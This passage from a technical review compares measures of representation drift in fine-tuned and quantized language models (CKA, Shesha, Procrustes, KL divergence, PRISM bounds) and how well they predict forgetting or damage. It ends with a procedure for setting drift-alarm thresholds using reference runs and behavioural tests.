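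Raju's own measure, Shesha, uses the cosine distance between every pair of prompts, or 1,225 distances per model for 50 prompts. The drift score is 1 minus the Spearman correlation between the two models' distances, so it depends only on their order. The drift score averaged 25.1% across the model pairs, while 1 minus debiased CKA averaged 12.9%. The gap was widest for the Llama models, at 34.0% and 6.5%.

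Raju's conclusion that the rank measure detects nearly twice as much change as CKA compares two percentages that are on different scales. Suppose the 50 prompts form two tight groups of 25, far apart. Fine-tuning keeps the groups but scrambles the order of the small distances within them and, separately, the order of the large distances between them. Linear CKA stays close to 1, because the separation between the groups accounts for nearly all the variance. The rank correlation falls to about 0.75, a drift of 25%, because ranking exaggerates small differences between nearly equal distances.

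The rank scale and CKA's weighting of large directions are more plausible reasons for the gap between CKA and the drift score than the paper's main explanation, which is that CKA misses changes because it ignores rotation. Rotation can't account for the gap, since rotating a model's hidden states doesn't change the cosine distances between them either. Another version of Shesha splits the hidden dimensions into two halves and does depend on the axes, but the formula for the drift score doesn't use it.

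The prompt sets are also small, at 50 prompts each, so even debiased CKA has a large random error. Raju applied chat formatting wherever a model's tokenizer supplied a template, so if only the instruction-tuned model had one, the two models received different text.

Pythia-1B and its "deduped" counterpart are an accidental baseline because they were pretrained separately, rather than one being fine-tuned from the other. Their CKA drift was 3.5%, the lowest of all 23 pairs, and their rank drift was 10.6%, the second lowest. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that instruction tuning usually changes a model more than pretraining it again, which would be surprising. Chat formatting could have inflated the other pairs' scores, or a very large first-token vector could have made the two Pythia models look alike.

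The Procrustes scores are also odd, because they are lower than the CKA drift for all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion weights and higher for all 12 larger pairs. This seems more likely to come from a difference in the computation than from such an abrupt difference between the models.

### Noise that damages a model

Raju next added increasing amounts of random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. At each of 51 noise levels, Raju measured the drift and the loss of accuracy in sentiment classification. The rank correlation between the two was 0.937 for CKA, 0.935 for Procrustes and 0.927 for the new measure. For 15 language models, the correlations were 0.912, 0.903 and 0.915, in the same order.

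In the experiment, the three measures tracked this kind of damage about equally well. The values are high partly because more noise both increases drift and lowers accuracy, so any score that rises with the noise would do well, including the noise level itself. Fine-tuning is a harder case because it can also improve a model.

Raju also tested how well a model's geometry predicts the effect of steering, defined here as pushing the model's vectors along a classifier's direction to lower the classifier's accuracy. Across 35 models on real sentiment data, a version of Shesha that uses the correct labels had a correlation of 0.96 with the effect, compared with 0.10 for the version without labels and 0.89 for a standard measure of class separation. A measure that uses information about the task can therefore predict the effect of steering even when a general measure does not.

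### False alarms depend on the threshold

The paper's strongest practical claim is that Procrustes raises too many false alarms, meaning drift scores above the threshold when accuracy has fallen by less than 1%. In the text, the false-alarm rate is 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for both CKA and the new measure. In a figure based on 124 observations, it is 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for the new measure. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the rate for Procrustes is about six times the rate for the new measure in both cases.

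These are some of the results from the noise experiment on sentence-embedding models:

| Noise | Accuracy lost | New measure | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 |
| 0.50 | 22.5% | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.716 |

Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the Procrustes score but more than quadruples the other two. For small changes, the Procrustes score is proportional to the size of the change, while the other two are roughly proportional to its square, so Procrustes always looks far more sensitive near zero.

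Raju used a 5% threshold for detecting drift with every measure. Procrustes exceeds it at a noise level of 0.04, before accuracy has changed at all. With a 15% threshold, Procrustes would have detected drift at about the same point as the new measure did with 5%. Raju attributes the false alarms to small disturbances accumulating in the spectral tail. These disturbances may contribute, but the difference in scale between the measures is a simpler explanation.

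The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, supports this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On changes made with LoRA matrices, it was 0.990 for the new measure, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. When Raju allowed 5% false alarms, the new measure detected 90.2% of harmful cases and Procrustes 85.4%, a difference of about five points, compared with the earlier sixfold difference in false alarms.

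The claim that the new measure warns earlier than CKA has the same weakness. The new measure passed the 5% threshold before CKA in 19 of 26 models and at the same time in the other seven. But its scores are higher than CKA's at every noise level in the table, so it was bound to pass a shared threshold no later than CKA.

### Similar drift, different damage

Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, fine-tuned a model rather than only adding noise. The model, E5-base-v2, turns texts into vectors for search and was pretrained contrastively, meaning it learned to place matching texts close together. Tonmoy continued this objective in some runs and switched to predicting masked words in others, with three seeds for each kind of run.

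The table gives linear CKA with the original model on two sets of probe texts, and the change in search quality on the matching benchmark. Search quality is nDCG@10, a score for the ranking of the top ten results, in percentage points:

| Change to E5 | CKA, MS MARCO texts | MS MARCO score | CKA, NFCorpus texts | NFCorpus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random LoRA-sized change | 1.000 | 0.0 | 1.000 | +3.4 |
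| Contrastive, LoRA | 0.884 | −2.1 | 0.908 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 0.854 | −2.8 | 0.893 | −1.6 |
| Random noise in all weights | 0.880 | −1.3 | 0.864 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia | 0.820 | −9.7 | 0.768 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO | 0.807 | −10.2 | 0.738 | −12.7 |

The abstract describes CKA as fixed at about 0.83, while contrastive LoRA kept search performance within the original model's margin of error and masked-word training on the same texts cut it by about 10 points. The CKA values differ more than this suggests, at 0.884 for contrastive LoRA and 0.807 for masked-word training. These correspond to distances of 0.48 and 0.62 between scaled Gram matrices, so masked-word training moved the representations 29% farther. But it reduced search performance about five times as much on MS MARCO and nine times as much on NFCorpus, so drift was a poor guide to the amount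 of damage.

Tonmoy also says that CKA does not distinguish the harmful changes from the harmless ones, but the results in the table suggest that it can. On MS MARCO, every version with a CKA of 0.854 or more lost less than 3 points, and both versions below that lost about 10. On NFCorpus texts, CKA ranks all six versions in the same order as their NFCorpus scores. This suggests that probe texts should come from the task one wants to protect, though six versions of one model can't establish a rule.

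A second experiment is stronger evidence that drift doesn't always mean damage. BERT originally learned by predicting masked words, so more of the same training changed it little. It kept 84% of each text's ten nearest neighbours and gained 1.2 points on NFCorpus, a search benchmark. Contrastive training kept only 32% of the neighbours but raised the score by 16.0 points. A drift score measures only the size of a change, so it can't distinguish an improvement from damage.

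Other studies suggest a limited relationship. In post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) found that lower CKA with the base model was associated with worse predictions on held-out text, but the rank correlation was only 0.35. *The System Prompt Illusion* reports a correlation of 0.761 across 17 models between how deeply system prompts changed CKA and how much the wording of the outputs varied. However, that study changed the prompts rather than the weights, and varied wording is neither good nor bad in itself. Weight distance is also a limited predictor of behaviour. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* found that models whose weights moved equally far during narrow training could generalize very differently.

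### Forgetting and the change in outputs

Reinforcement learning seems to disturb both hidden states and old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on maths, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks.

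On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity of hidden states to those of the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Similarity was measured with CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Less drift went with less forgetting, but a comparison of two methods doesn't show that drift predicts forgetting in individual runs.

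For that, Shenfeld and colleagues used a very small network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, in hundreds of runs per method, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They then fitted a curve to forgetting for each possible predictor:

| Predictor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Change in output probabilities (forward KL divergence) | 0.96 |
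| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

KL divergence measures how far the new output probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the original ones $\pi_0$. For an input $x$ with possible answers $y$, it is

$$\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

and Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over inputs from the new task. They didn't need any data from the old one. In the language models, this average still explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The same change in activations, by contrast, went with different amounts of forgetting depending on the training method.

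The activation scores in this comparison were plain distances between hidden states. The table doesn't include CKA or CKNNA, so either might have done better. Still, one experiment supports the focus on outputs. It used supervised training on the correct labels that would change the network's output probabilities least, and this caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

### From hidden states to the loss

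A language model's output head is a matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) uses the linearity of this step to derive a limit on how much a given movement of the hidden states can change the loss.

They first split the average squared movement into two parts. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' uncentered tables for the same $n$ tokens, and let $r_X$ and $r_Y$ be the root-mean-square lengths of their rows. Let $\Omega$ be the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long vector. Then

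$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert X-Y\rVert_F^2=(r_X-r_Y)^2+2r_Xr_Y(1-\Omega)$$

The first part is a change of scale, and the second, which Lin and Sun call shape, is everything else. With this choice of $\Omega$, shape includes rotations and shifts of the mean, which linear CKA ignores.

The next step is to find how sensitive the loss is to movement. Let $h_j$ be the output head's column for token $j$, $p_j$ the probability the model gives that token, and $y$ the correct token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is

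$$\sum_{j\neq y}p_j(h_j-h_y)$$

The probabilities of the wrong tokens add up to at most 1, so the gradient can't be longer than $K$, the largest distance between any two columns. Moving a hidden state by a distance $s$ therefore changes the loss by at most $Ks$. Adding a term for changes in the head itself gives the full limit:

$$|\Delta\text{loss}|\le K\sqrt{(r_X-r_Y)^2+2r_Xr_Y(1-\Omega)}+\sqrt2\,\lVert S^{1/2}(H_X-H_Y)\rVert_F$$

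$H_X$ and $H_Y$ are the two heads, and $S=Y^\top Y/n$ gives more weight to directions that the hidden states actually use.

Lin and Sun applied this to quantized models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. In a 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical length rose from 139.0 to 143.9 and $\Omega$ was 0.775, so the scale part was about 24 and the shape part about 9,000. With $K=2.61$, the hidden states contributed 248 to the limit on the change in loss and the head contributed 20, for a total of 268. The measured change was 0.37.

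A limit more than 700 times the true value is useless as an estimate. Even a model that assigned equal probability to each of Llama's 128,256 tokens would have a loss of only 11.8. The limit is loose because it assumes that every token is as sensitive as the worst case, and increases and decreases in loss partly cancel in the average.

It still ranks models well by their change in loss. The average rank correlation was 0.875 for quantized models and 0.831 for checkpoints from LoRA fine-tuning. CKA reached 0.899 on the quantized models, but the differences between measures weren't statistically reliable. As in Raju's noise experiment, a single cause probably drives both the drift and the change in loss. Quantizing to fewer bits distorts hidden states and raises the loss, and later fine-tuning checkpoints usually show more drift and more forgetting.

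The same pass through the model also produces the loss, so with enough text one can measure the loss directly. With only eight text sequences, however, a version of the limit that first aligns the hidden states ranked quantized Llama models better than the measured loss did (0.932 against 0.795). The measured loss needed 128 sequences to rank them as well.

Separating the three sources of change is more useful than the limit itself. In a 6-bit version of Qwen3-8B tested on reading comprehension, the output head contributed 77 to the limit and the hidden states contributed 27. Linear CKA, the Fréchet distance, effective rank and the participation ratio don't measure changes in the output head, so they would all miss the larger contribution.

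Lin and Sun also tested whether preventing drift reduces forgetting. While fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they penalised changes in shape on 32 reference texts. The average change in loss on other benchmarks fell from 0.843 to 0.681. Training directly on the same 32 texts lowered it only to 0.764. This is better evidence than a correlation because Lin and Sun intervened on the drift. In settings with little drift to begin with, the penalty changed the average by less than 10% in either direction.

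### Setting an alarm threshold

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) show why reference runs are useful. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 10,000 invented facts about places, using realistic names such as "Bergadena" in one run and random identifiers in another. The model's accuracy on questions about real places fell by 10.3 points after the run with realistic names and by 2.1 points after the run with identifiers.

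Drift on the real places, measured as 1 minus cosine similarity at layer 14, rose to about 5% in both runs during the first pass through the data, as the model learned the question format. It then stayed at about 5% in the run with identifiers but rose to about 11% in the run with realistic names. A threshold below 5% would have flagged both runs. The run with identifiers shows how much drift to expect from the training format alone.

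The same approach works as a general procedure:

1. Choose the behaviours to protect, and the tests for them, before looking at any drift scores.
2. Train harmless reference runs with different seeds and otherwise the same recipe. Use the behavioural tests to check that they really are harmless.
3. Train a few runs that damage the behaviour on purpose. If their drift looks like that of the reference runs, the alarm can't detect this kind of damage.
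4. Choose the layers and probe texts in advance, including texts from the tasks to protect. For each measure and layer, subtract the average of the reference runs and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Take the largest absolute result as the run's combined score. Set the threshold at the highest combined score in a second group of reference runs that played no part in step 4.
6. Apply the same threshold to every new run of this kind. A change of base model or objective requires new reference runs.

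Dividing by the standard deviation puts each measure on the scale of its own ordinary variation, which avoids the problem of a shared 5% threshold. The size of the second group sets the false alarm rate, which is 25% with three runs and 10% with nine.

The combined score matters because checking each measure separately raises the chance of a false alarm. Four measures at five layers make 20 checks. If the checks were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, 64% of harmless runs would set off at least one alarm.

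Comparing only the pattern of change across layers can hide a difference in its size. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports that the CKA profile over layers had a correlation of 0.99 across three fine-tuning seeds. This suggests that the change occurs at similar layers in each run, but two runs would have a correlation of 1 even if one changed twice as much as the other at every layer.

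When harmful runs are rare, even a good alarm can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are harmful, and the alarm flags 90% of the harmful runs and 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 18 harmful runs and 49 harmless ones, so only 27% of the flagged runs are harmful.

An alarm should therefore lead to behavioural tests. The quickest checks are the loss on held-out text and the KL divergence of the outputs, which come from the same forward pass as the hidden states. The next step is to run the tests chosen in step 1 on the base model, the flagged model and the reference runs. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 questions, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a real drop of two points would be only just detectable.

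Classifiers fitted to hidden states can also be misleading. Using identical vectors, Tonmoy got 63.5% accuracy from a classifier trained on 2,000 examples and 92.1% from a better-tuned one trained on 10,000. During fine-tuning, the weaker classifier improved by almost 15 points while the stronger one stayed flat, so anyone using only the weaker one would have seen what looked like a large change in the model.

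Runs that don't set off the alarm need behavioural tests too if training could have changed the output head.
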